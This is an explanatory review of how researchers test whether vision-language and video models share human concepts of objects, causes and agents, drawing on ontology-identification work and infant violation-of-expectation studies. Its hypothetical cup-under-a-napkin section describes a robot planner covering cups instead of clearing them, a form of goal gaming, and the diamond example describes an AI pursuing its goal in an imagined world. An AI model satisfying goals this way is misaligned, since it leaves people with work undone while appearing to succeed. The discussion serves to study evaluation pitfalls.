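# Testing whether multimodal models share human concepts of objects, causes and agents

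## Ontology mismatch and what it means to share a concept

Multimodal models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that take in images or video, usually together with text. Whether they represent everyday things such as cups, spills, breakages and people the way humans do is a question for both cognitive science and AI safety, because people state goals and rules in the same everyday terms. Someone who tells a household robot to clear the table without breaking anything relies on the robot to apply "cup" and "breakage" to the same things they would. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue on these grounds in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need shared concepts before anyone can try to align their values. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a jaywalking pedestrian. In their account, the car's software had no concept of a person crossing a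 street away from a crosswalk.

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with infants and young children, whose concepts they have to infer from behaviour. Researchers now adapt the psychologists' tests to multimodal models.

### Vision-language models and video models

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It usually has three main parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the patches and the question as one sequence. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), training changes only the projector, using examples that each combine an image, a question and an answer. The encoder and the language model stay fixed, so whatever the language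 model has learned about cups, for example, comes from text, and the projector connects pictures to it. Such a model may answer a question about a picture correctly from the wording alone, so the experiments also include a "blind" run without images. The difference between the scores with and without images measures what the images contribute.

A video model learns from video to predict or generate what is missing or what comes next. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Training hides regions of a clip, and the model predicts an internal summary of each hidden region rather than its pixels. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), its developers added about 62 hours of robot video and used the resulting model to plan the movements of a robot arm. Such a system contains a world model, a part that predicts how a situation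 will develop, including after an action. The distinction between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a single model that takes text, images, audio and video and produces video.

### Ontology and the diamond example

Ontology in philosophy is the study of the nature of reality, but computer scientists also use the word for the way a particular system represents reality (Pärnpuu, 2016, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*). In this second sense, an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or system uses to represent the world. Two ontologies of the same kitchen can have almost nothing in common. One might list cups, a table and a person, while the other lists patches of colour and the ways they move.

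The choice of ontology matters when giving a machine a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers goals expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. These states are defined in the machine's ontology, so if the machine replaces that ontology with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

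The textbook case, from the reference page *Ontology identification* on the forum LessWrong, is an AI whose only goal is to make diamond. Diamond is convenient because, unlike happiness or fairness, it seems to have a precise definition: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their AI represents each atom as a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers then write a utility function that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

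This works as long as the AI's best account of the world consists of such objects. When the AI discovers nuclear physics, its new account contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 objects. The programmers would want it to conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and to keep making diamond. But the counting rule doesn't lead to that conclusion, and there is now nothing for it to count.

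The outcome is odder still if the AI can only consider hypotheses in which atoms are the basic units of matter. The simplest such hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is a universe containing an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would try to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer universe and would disregard the world its programmers live in.

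Even the sensible translation leaves a choice open. An atom of carbon-14 has six protons, and two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. The original goal does not settle whether this atom counts as carbon, because the people who wrote it did not know about neutrons. The problem can also arise without new physics. The LessWrong page predicts that it would appear well before any such discovery, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

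### Mismatch and identification

Ontology mismatch is a difference between a person's ontology and a model's that changes what a goal or question means. Many differences have no such effect. For instance, a robot may store cups as clouds of points in space and still track exactly the items its owner calls cups.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes several possible mismatches between a model's concepts and human ones. A model might work at a finer level than people do, using atoms where people think of solid bodies. It might also work at a higher level, forecasting social trends from principles that never mention what any individual wants or believes. ARC considers the atomic case useful to imagine but unlikely. It worries most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and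 may not even be recognisable as categories. As evidence that this could happen, ARC points to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal computation but could not recognise a good deal of the rest.

Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to the things people's goals refer to. ARC treats it as one of the main difficulties in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same categories, which would make the task easier if true.

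De Blanc gives a small example in which an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one and U the agent's utility function, which applies only to states in O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state in O₁ into a state in O₀, or into a probability distribution over such states. The agent can then value a new state s by translating it first, as U(φ(s)).

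To choose φ, de Blanc requires that the two ontologies make matching predictions. If a state in the new ontology is translated into the old one, the effect of a step to the left or right is predicted there, and the answer is translated back, the result should be as close as possible to the prediction made directly in the new ontology. The same has to hold in the opposite direction, and for what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the two ends of the five-position corridor with the two ends of the four-position one, and split the middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end, which is the intuitive result.

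The method worked because the two corridors have almost the same structure. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies. It also needs both ontologies written out in full, which nobody can do for a person or a large neural network.

### Mistaking what a person wants

Mismatch also causes trouble when a machine tries to work out a person's goals. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. The standard version assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of their surroundings. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather buy it at a bakery than at a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice does not know the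 building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked wrongly concludes that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues turned the story into a set of mazes, each with two goals and several square blocks. Some blocks had notches that a traveller could pass through. Simulated travellers either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid. One learning program inferred only the traveller's values, while another inferred the traveller's values and beliefs about the maze together. Both did well when the traveller knew about the notches. When the traveller treated every block as solid, as in Alice's case, it reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The program that inferred only values inferred with high confidence that the traveller preferred the other goal, while the joint program got the preference right. The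 judgements of 100 human participants who watched the same routes were much closer to those of the joint program.

The paper also gives a limit on how costly the mistake can be. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the planner gives to each later step compared with the one before, let R be the largest possible reward, and let D be the largest difference between the true effects of an action and the effects the person expects. The loss in performance is at most

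γ × R × D / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.9, the factor that multiplies R and D is 90. With γ at 0.99 it is 9,900, so a small conceptual difference can in principle make a long-horizon plan much worse. This is an upper bound, and typical losses may be far smaller. The joint program's success also depended on having the right alternative, a maze with solid blocks, among the possibilities it considered. No one has a list of the alternatives for cups and breakages.

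### What counts as a human concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) avoids the dispute by focusing on what concepts are used for. One use is sorting cases. For example, the concept of a metro applies to the London metro and the Munich metro but not to a bus. Another use is performing tasks. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before, and she may have it only in part, for instance if she can't add negative numbers. Freiesleben defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

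Under this broad definition, people do not all have the same concepts. Rane and colleagues describe the well-known finding that young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. An adult, who has the concept of volume, disagrees. A child and an adult might also disagree about how to divide juice fairly, even though they want the same thing and use the same word for it. Anyone who claims that a model shares "the human concept" of an amount therefore needs to specify whose concept they mean. When adults set the goal, the relevant concept is normally the adult's.

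### Five grades of sharing

A model can share a concept with people to different degrees. It may use the same word, judge ordinary cases the same way, make the same errors and have difficulty with the same cases, have an internal state with the same function, or judge unusual cases the same way. Agreement on unusual cases is the most important kind for specifying goals and the hardest to establish.

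Using the same word as people do is weak evidence that a model shares their concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a speaker of an unknown language point towards a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or a part of a rabbit still attached to the rest, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Giving a correct definition is not enough either. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven language models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time, but even then they often failed to classify, produce or edit examples of it. Current models are much stronger, so those failure rates are a poor guide to them, but any test of concepts still has to allow for the gap between defining a concept and applying it.

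Agreement on ordinary cases is better evidence, and most benchmarks measure it. But a model can still agree with people by using a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the right answer. In the standard example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its labels match people's on photographs with the usual backgrounds.

Success of this sort doesn't settle how a network will handle unusual cases, because training pushes the network towards the most probable answer given the input. As Freiesleben notes, this standard determines the best answer only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. For any other input, every answer is equally good by this standard. Two networks can therefore both predict the cases that occur perfectly and disagree about all the rest.

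A stricter comparison looks at mistakes. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time may go wrong on the same pictures, which suggests that they work in similar ways, or on different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency, written κ. It starts with the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

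κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each misjudge 10 pictures out of 100, by chance they would both be right on 81 and both wrong on 1, an agreement of 0.82. If they actually share five mistakes, they agree on 90 pictures, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that they misjudge exactly the same pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in the usual training data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. At the accuracy in this example, that range corresponds to two to five shared mistakes out of ten.

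*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that the measure records whether an answer was wrong but ignores what the answer was. If a person mistakes a leopard for a cheetah and a model mistakes it for an elephant, the measure counts both as the same error. κ can also be high for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Dim light and clutter make a picture hard for almost any observer, so a model and a person may misclassify the same photographs even if their concepts of a leopard differ.

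These comparisons all concern behaviour, but researchers can also look inside the model. Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the model processes instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's contribution to the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben concludes that neural networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but that the evidence that single units represent them is very weak.

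If an internal state meets both conditions, there is reason to expect sensible behaviour beyond the test set, since the model will probably use the same mechanism there. This is not guaranteed, because researchers check both conditions on particular inputs. Freiesleben cites a proposal by Boge that networks develop stand-ins, which support the same inferences as a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its links to other concepts. In other contexts, a stand-in could lead to different inferences than the real concept would.

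That leaves agreement on unusual cases, where the human standard is sometimes unclear. The LessWrong page compares the carbon-14 question with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People have long used "person" for beings with whole human minds, and a chimpanzee has only some parts of such a mind. Thoughtful people disagree about the answer, so there is no single human verdict for a model to match. Many other unusual cases have a clear answer. Hardly anyone doubts that a cup under a napkin is still a cup, and a model that gives a different answer has a different concept.

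### A cup under a napkin

Results on ordinary and unusual cases can differ widely. Suppose a robot's concept of a cup applies only to cups it can see. Its developers show it 100 scenes, ask in each whether there is a cup on the table, and compare its answers with those of people who watched someone lay the table. In 98 scenes nothing covers a cup, and the robot and the people agree. In the other two, the only cup is under a napkin, and the people say there is a cup while the robot says there isn't. They agree in 98% of the scenes overall but in neither of the scenes with a hidden cup.

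The developers then connect the concept to a planner, a program that searches for actions whose predicted results satisfy a goal, and set the goal of leaving no cups on the table. The planner can satisfy this goal by having the robot carry a cup to the kitchen or, more quickly, drop a napkin over it. Over 100 runs, the robot takes the cups away in 40 and covers them in 60. All 100 tables are clear under the robot's concept, but people still find cups on 60 of them, so agreement has dropped to 40%.

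The concept stays the same throughout. Agreement is 1 minus the proportion of scenes with a hidden cup, so it fell from 0.98 to 0.40 when the planner raised that proportion from 0.02 to 0.60. This happened because the planner selects outcomes by the robot's verdict and by how little effort they take. If a wrong verdict saves effort, a thorough search is likely to find the mistake and use it. A test score averaged over the scenes that testers happened to collect may therefore not hold for the scenes a planner produces.

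Comparing the robot's errors with people's might also have missed the problem. If the developers had used photographs of the finished tables, people would have overlooked the covered cups too, and the robot would have matched their answers on every picture, including the mistakes. A search inside the robot could also have missed the problem if it used only scenes with visible cups. Some part of the robot would have been active for every cup, and removing that part would have stopped the robot from finding any.

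Adding more scenes of the same kind helps only slowly. If 2% of scenes contain a hidden cup, a random set of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none. A test with 50 visible cups and 50 hidden ones would expose the fault immediately, because agreement would be only 50%, but the test's designer has to think of hiding the cups.

Infants are a natural comparison because they show concepts of objects, causes and agents before they can speak, so they cannot pass a test just by having practised using the right words. Psychologists have had to construct unusual cases to test them. In the violation-of-expectation method, for instance, they show an infant a possible event and an impossible one and measure which surprises the infant more.

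## How infants' concepts are tested without words, and how the tests are adapted to models

The psychologist Jean Piaget judged infants' concepts by what they did with their hands. Infants younger than about nine months who watch someone cover a toy with a cloth do not lift the cloth, although they can grasp both cloth and toy. Piaget concluded that for them an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman questioned this conclusion in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985). Getting the toy requires lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy, and infants only begin to coordinate two such actions at about nine months. A younger infant might therefore represent the toy under the cloth but be unable to retrieve it.

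Three psychologists devised a test that requires infants only to look. It relies on habituation, the decline in an infant's attention when the same event repeats. Habituated infants usually look longer again when something changes, so their looking times show which changes they notice. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see a possible event, which fits a rule such as solidity, and an impossible one, which breaks it. *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009) treats reliably longer looking at the impossible event as evidence that infants expect events to follow the rule, provided the experiment has appropriate controls. Much of the later dispute concerns whether the controls are good enough.

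### The rotating screen

The best-known version is in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987). The first experiment tested 24 infants with an average age of 4 months and 14 days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a display with a cardboard screen lying flat on its floor. The screen could swing up and away from the infant like a drawbridge.

In the habituation phase, the screen repeatedly swung through 180 degrees and back with nothing behind it. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row, or after 60 seconds of looking. Trials continued until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half that of the first three, or until the ninth trial. Most infants needed six or seven trials.

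Half of the infants then saw a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose and hid the box, stopped at 112 degrees, where it would have touched the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen continued to 180 degrees, lay flat where the box had been, and then swung back to reveal the box intact. An experimenter had lowered the box on a hidden platform and raised it again. The two events alternated for up to four pairs of trials, while two observers who could not see the display recorded when the infant was looking.

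Infants had already seen the full swing during habituation, but the shorter swing was new. An infant who forgot about the hidden box should therefore have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was the possible event. To find the impossible event more surprising, an infant had to represent the box as still there (object permanence) and as something the screen could not pass through (solidity). Success is therefore evidence for both concepts, but researchers could not tell from a failure which one was missing.

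Infants might also simply enjoy watching a bigger movement. To check this, the other 12 infants saw the same two screen movements without a box. The average looking times were:

| Group | Full swing (180°) | Short swing (112°) |
|---|---|---|
| Box behind the screen | 29.2 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| No box | 15.1 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

Only the infants who had seen the box looked longer at the full swing.

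The results for younger infants were less clear. Among 40 infants averaging 3 months and 24 days, Baillargeon found no overall difference in looking time. The data then showed that infants who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds against 14.7), while slow habituators did not (23.5 against 27.7). Because a split found after seeing the data can easily be due to chance, Baillargeon repeated the experiment with 24 more infants and a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box, and found the same pattern.

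### Core knowledge

Baillargeon considered two explanations of how such young infants could have these expectations. One, proposed by Elizabeth Spelke, was that infants are born with a conception of objects as bounded things that exist and move continuously. The other was that they are born with a learning mechanism that needs only a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of things. The experiments could not show which explanation was correct.

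Spelke's proposal grew into the core knowledge hypothesis, which is that infants have early, specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, cite evidence that infants look longer when an agent switches goals or acts irrationally. Signs of core knowledge sometimes appear even in newborns.

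Researchers can test a model without settling whether infants' concepts are inborn. For this purpose, the hypothesis that they are inborn is useful mainly because it provides a list of concepts that people rely on before they have language, and an experimental method for testing each one. If a model acquired one of these concepts from video alone, that would show the concept can be learned from that much video, but not that infants learn it the same way.

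### What longer looking shows

Other psychologists doubted that infants' looking times in the rotating-screen test had anything to do with hidden objects. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, pointed out that infants who have not finished taking in an event may prefer seeing it again to seeing something new. An infant who was still taking in the screen's full swing would look longer at the impossible event because the swing was familiar, whether or not the infant remembered the box.

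To separate these explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the full swing alone, the possible event or the impossible event. Every infant then saw all three, plus a short swing without a box. The researchers modelled looking time as

looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

where L is the general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the swing since habituation, B the effect of a change in whether a box was present, and P the effect of impossibility. Each term is added if the change or impossibility is present and subtracted if it is not. S and B can be negative, which means a preference for the familiar.

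The model fitted well without P, and adding P explained almost nothing more. The 12 infants who were habituated in the same way as Baillargeon's looked for 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 at the possible one, the reverse of the original result, although the difference was not statistically significant. Infants also did not take longer to habituate to the impossible event, as they might be expected to if it surprised them. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen the full swing only three times looked longer at the impossible event. After seven viewings, infants looked slightly longer at the possible one.

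This is strong evidence that familiarity affects looking, but familiarity does not fully explain Baillargeon's results. In the equation, the preference for the full swing over the short one depends only on S, so it should be equally large with and without a box. Baillargeon's infants preferred the full swing by 11.5 seconds with the box and not at all without it. Familiarity alone can explain that only if the two groups of 12 happened to differ in how much of the swing they had taken in. But the idea that infants recognise the impossible event does not explain why the result did not appear in the repeat, where the infants were about a month older and should have found the task easier.

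Attempts to replicate this experiment have had mixed results. Bogartz and colleagues describe a study by Schilling that reproduced the original result, but also found that infants looked longer at the possible event when they had first become familiar with the short swing. Cohen and Cashon found no preference for the impossible event. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer found that infants who had not been through habituation looked longer at the larger movement even when there was no box.

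The method as a whole has a better record. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, but did not include the rotating-screen experiments. For each study, the researchers calculated how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and how much longer at the expected event than at the last habituation trial. The second difference measures the response to something that merely looks new.

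Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events and 1.7 seconds longer at new but expected ones. These effects were 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations. The effect of unexpectedness was above zero in 62 of the 76 studies. One statistical test suggested that studies with weak results were missing from the literature, but another did not. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, still reliably above zero.

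Kunin and colleagues found that different factors predicted how much longer infants looked at unexpected events and at new sights. The same factors should predict both effects if longer looking at unexpected events were only a response to visual novelty. The response to unexpected events was larger in younger infants, whereas the response to new sights was larger when the experimenters had used full habituation rather than a fixed number of trials. Infants who habituated faster also responded more to new sights but not to unexpected events. This last finding does not support Baillargeon's division between fast and slow habituators, at least as a general rule.

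The two responses therefore seem to be at least partly separate, but this does not show that a concept produces the response to unexpected events. An infant could have learned how a certain kind of scene usually unfolds without having any general idea of a solid object. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* raises the question of whether infants look longer only because they have detected something surprising or also because they want to explore and explain it. Looking time can also miss differences. In Dunn and Bremner (2016), *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, six-month-olds looked longer both when they saw a new object and when an experimenter had secretly switched one object for another. Only their glances towards other people distinguished the two cases, as they glanced more often after the secret switch.

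Psychologists disagree about whether to keep using the violation-of-expectation method. Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that they should abandon it, because it depends on too many questionable assumptions and its findings are inconclusive. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool used in thousands of studies. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, review the criticisms and replies, and warn against dismissing five decades of findings in advance. Part of the dispute can be tested directly, and in *ManyBabies 5*, Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) planned a study across many laboratories of whether infants shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new.

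### Seeing or thinking

Researchers who accept the findings still disagree about which part of the mind produces infants' expectations. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, suggests that many of these expectations may come from mid-level vision, the stage of seeing that groups what reaches the eye into surfaces and objects and tracks them as they move or pass behind things. On this view, infants expect a hidden box to still be there because their visual system continues to represent it, not because they reason that it must be.

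The main evidence is that infants and adults have trouble in similar situations. When a single object such as a cracker splits in two, infants lose track of how much there is, and adults also have more trouble tracking it visually. Infants expect agents to take efficient paths, and adults stop seeing one shape as chasing another if the chaser doesn't move efficiently. Spelke once held that people grasp objects by thought rather than perception, but now says that research on adults refuted this and places core knowledge somewhere between perception and belief.

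Scholl acknowledges that core knowledge and mid-level vision match imperfectly. Infants seem to distinguish shapes that help others from shapes that hinder them, and nobody has shown that vision alone can do this. The words people use for objects also affect how infants track those objects, although language is thought to have little influence on mid-level vision. Conversely, adults' vision can recover the shape of an object under a cloth, but most accounts of core knowledge don't include this ability.

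If Scholl is right, an infant can pass the screen test without being able to use the hidden box for anything else, such as planning to fetch it. The cloth test may show this gap, since Bogartz and colleagues say the difficulty of coordinating two actions probably does not explain all of infants' failures to reach for hidden objects. A model could have the same gap if it correctly predicts that a hidden cup will reappear but its planner uses a concept that covers only visible cups.

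### A surprise score for video models

Video models have no looking time to measure, but they do make predictions. A tester can show one the beginning of a clip, let it predict what follows, and compare the prediction with what happens. The comparison may use the frames themselves or features, the internal summaries that a model such as V-JEPA 2 predicts. If d is the distance between a prediction and the actual frame or feature, and the clip has T time steps, the surprise score is

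surprise = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

The tester calculates the model's prediction error for a possible clip and a matching impossible one. The pair counts as correct if the error is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing gets 50% of pairs right on average. Researchers have tested V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2, this way.

Suppose each clip has 50 frames and the distance is normally 0.20. In the impossible clip, it rises to 0.40 for the five frames in which the screen passes through the box. That clip then averages 0.22, against 0.20 for the possible clip, and the pair counts as correct. But if the possible clip had a patterned screen that was harder to predict and averaged 0.23, the pair would count as wrong even though the model's error had risen at the right moment. A pair can also count as correct when the model has ignored the box, because a full swing contains more movement than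 a short one and may be harder to predict for that reason alone. Running the same pair without the box, as Baillargeon did, would test for this. If the full swing still scored 0.02 higher, the original difference would not be evidence that the model had taken the box into account.

Prediction error also loses a distinction that looking time may preserve. Kunin and colleagues found that infants' responses to new sights and to unexpected events vary separately, but prediction error adds them together, so a strange texture and a vanishing object both raise the same score. Predicting features instead of pixels may reduce the effect of texture, but only if the features leave out irrelevant detail.

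Tests of models usually omit the habituation phase. An infant gets used to the screen during the session, while a model's familiarity with an event depends mostly on its training data, which the tester may know little about. The scoring also differs. With an effect of 0.29 standard deviations and normally distributed looking times, a randomly chosen look at an unexpected event would be longer than a randomly chosen look at an expected one only about 58% of the time. A video model that got 58% of its pairs right would look close to chance. Infant studies establish that a group has an expectation on average, so they don't provide a pass mark for a model.

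Moore, Oakes and colleagues, in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, show how to apply more of the infant method to machines. For Machine Common Sense, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, they designed tests in which AI systems watched short animated scenes and rated how plausible each one was. The systems' developers could generate practice scenes, but these showed only possible events and did not include all the shapes, sizes and movements in the test, so a system could not pass by learning what the testers' impossible events looked like. *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* likewise asks models trained only on expected scenes to label new ones as expected or surprising.

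Moore and colleagues also varied one feature of a scene at a time. Their object permanence test combines three kinds of object (familiar, new in size, new in shape), three outcomes (nothing odd, a disappearance, an appearance from nowhere) and three kinds of movement, which makes 27 types of scene. They produced 50 sets, each with its own wall colours, floor textures and other surface details. If a system fails only with new shapes, for instance, it has trouble generalising to them rather than with hidden objects in general. The results can also be compared with human development, because infants notice disappearances more readily than appearances and adults do the reverse.

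In a related test, an object passed behind two covers and, in the impossible version, never appeared in the gap between them. On the possible scenes, the systems of the time did better when nothing hid the object. All of them were also more likely to label a possible scene impossible than to label an impossible scene possible. This bias can make a test misleading. A system that labels 90% of impossible scenes and 60% of possible ones "impossible" scores 90% on the impossible scenes, but only 65% overall. Moore and colleagues therefore included scenes in which very little happens, to measure how often a system gives each answer by default. Comparing the two scores within a pair avoids part of the problem, since a constant tendency to rate everything as surprising raises both.

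### A question for vision-language models

Testers can ask a vision-language model whether the event in a clip could really happen, or which of two clips is impossible. Questions have an advantage over looking time and the surprise score because they let the tester ask about each concept separately. For example, "Is the box still behind the screen?" is about object permanence, and "Can the screen go any further?" is about solidity.

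Infants respond without being told to watch for something strange, whereas asking a model whether an event is impossible suggests that there may be something strange to find. The model also has to understand the question, connect its words with the right parts of the picture, keep the frames in order and answer in the required form, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at any of these steps. Even a right answer may come from general knowledge in the model's text training, and running the test without images reveals this only when the wording of the question is enough to answer it.

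Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, measured how much the wording of the instructions can affect a model's accuracy. Depending on the instructions, one small model, Qwen 0.8B, got between 48% and 84% right on a vocabulary task and between 28% and 57% on mathematics. The best wording also differed between models. Telling the model that it was an expert raised InternVL 8B's accuracy on pattern puzzles by 12.7 percentage points but lowered the smaller InternVL 2B's by 20.3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often hurt the smallest models' performance because they reached their output limit before giving an answer.

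These models were small, and larger ones may cope better with unusual wording. Still, when a model is tested with only one wording, a low score could mean either that it lacks the concept or that it had trouble following the instructions. Tan and colleagues dealt with this by trying many wordings first and then using one simple version for every model. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not guarantee that each model shows its full ability.

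### Comparing models with older children

Many tests based on infant research don't compare models with children. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *DEVBENCH* that one such benchmark, InfLevel, covers continuity, solidity and gravity but includes no human data. Their own benchmark compared models with people on seven language tasks. One task used looking times from 73 infants to estimate how similar pictures seemed to them. The agreement between two halves of the infant group was 0.251. The best trained model scored 0.138, while an untrained network with random settings scored 0.246. A model can evidently resemble a noisy measure of infants' looking without any learning.

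Older children give clearer answers than infants and can follow instructions, as a vision-language model must. In LEVANTE-bench, published in June 2026, Tan and colleagues compared 22 models with data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. Nineteen of the models have openly available weights, and the other three, GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are commercial. Each model answered every item in English at least ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

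The comparison has three levels. The first is whether the same tasks are hard for children and models, and the second is whether the same items within a task are hard. The third is whether they choose the same wrong answers. The children did not all see the same items, because the test adapted to their ability. The researchers therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each item, using the formula

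probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

with an allowance for guessing. Before that allowance, a child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance.

The results differed considerably between tasks:

| Task | What the child does | Models' accuracy | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | Relatively high | Depended on the model, and changed little with children's ability |
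| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | Relatively high | Larger models were closer to abler children, the smallest to less able ones |
| Mathematics | Answers questions on numbers, arithmetic and fractions | Relatively high | Same pattern as sentence understanding |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about the beliefs and emotions of people in a story | Higher in larger models | Same pattern as sentence understanding |
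| Matrix reasoning | Chooses the missing part of a pattern from four options | Low, and not high even in the commercial models | Depended on the model |
| Mental rotation | Decides which of two shapes is a turned copy and which a mirror image | About chance | Nearly the same for all models |

More accurate models tended to have scores that correlated more closely with children's across the tasks, but even the commercial models' scores matched the children's less closely than those of two random halves of the children matched each other. Relative to the children's pattern, the models did too well on vocabulary and too poorly on mental rotation. With only six tasks, one or two unusual results have a large effect on the correlation. Stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

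Within tasks, the agreement was mostly positive but small. Children were relatively good at addition and poor at fractions and multiplication, while the models had most trouble counting objects in pictures. In the stories, how well children did depended on whether a question was about what is real, emotions or false beliefs, but the models did about equally well on all three. High accuracy can also make this comparison impossible. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item in the analysis correctly, so no item was harder for them than any other.

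The third level goes further than the error consistency measure κ, which ignores what the wrong answer was. Here, let dᵢ be the share of children at a given level of ability who choose option i, and mᵢ the share of the model's runs that choose it. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of

dᵢ × ln(dᵢ / mᵢ)

A value of 0 means identical distributions, and higher values mean less similar ones. The values are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If a model never chooses an option that some children choose, the formula divides by zero, so Tan and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every share.

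This tiny number has a large effect. Suppose 70% of children choose the right picture and 30% choose one particular wrong picture, while a model chooses the right one every time. The wrong picture contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 10⁻¹²), or about 7.9 nats, and the right one contributes −0.25, for a total of about 7.7. A model that guesses at random among the four pictures scores 0.78, so this measure rates it as far closer to the children than the model that is always right. A model that chooses the children's wrong picture in one run out of ten, and the right picture in the other nine, scores 0.15.

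The measure therefore penalises consistency as well as unusual errors. This could help explain why small models seemed closer to less able children, whose answers spread over more options, and why models near chance on mental rotation all had low scores. The measure does not show that those models made the same mistakes as children for the same reasons.

Scores based on ten runs per item also depend a good deal on chance. A model that would choose a certain wrong picture 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of never choosing it in ten runs. In the example, that alone would raise the model's score from 0.15 to 7.7. Adding 0.001 instead of 10⁻¹² would reduce the penalty for the missing option from 7.9 nats to about 1.7, and with more runs, fewer options would be missing by chance.

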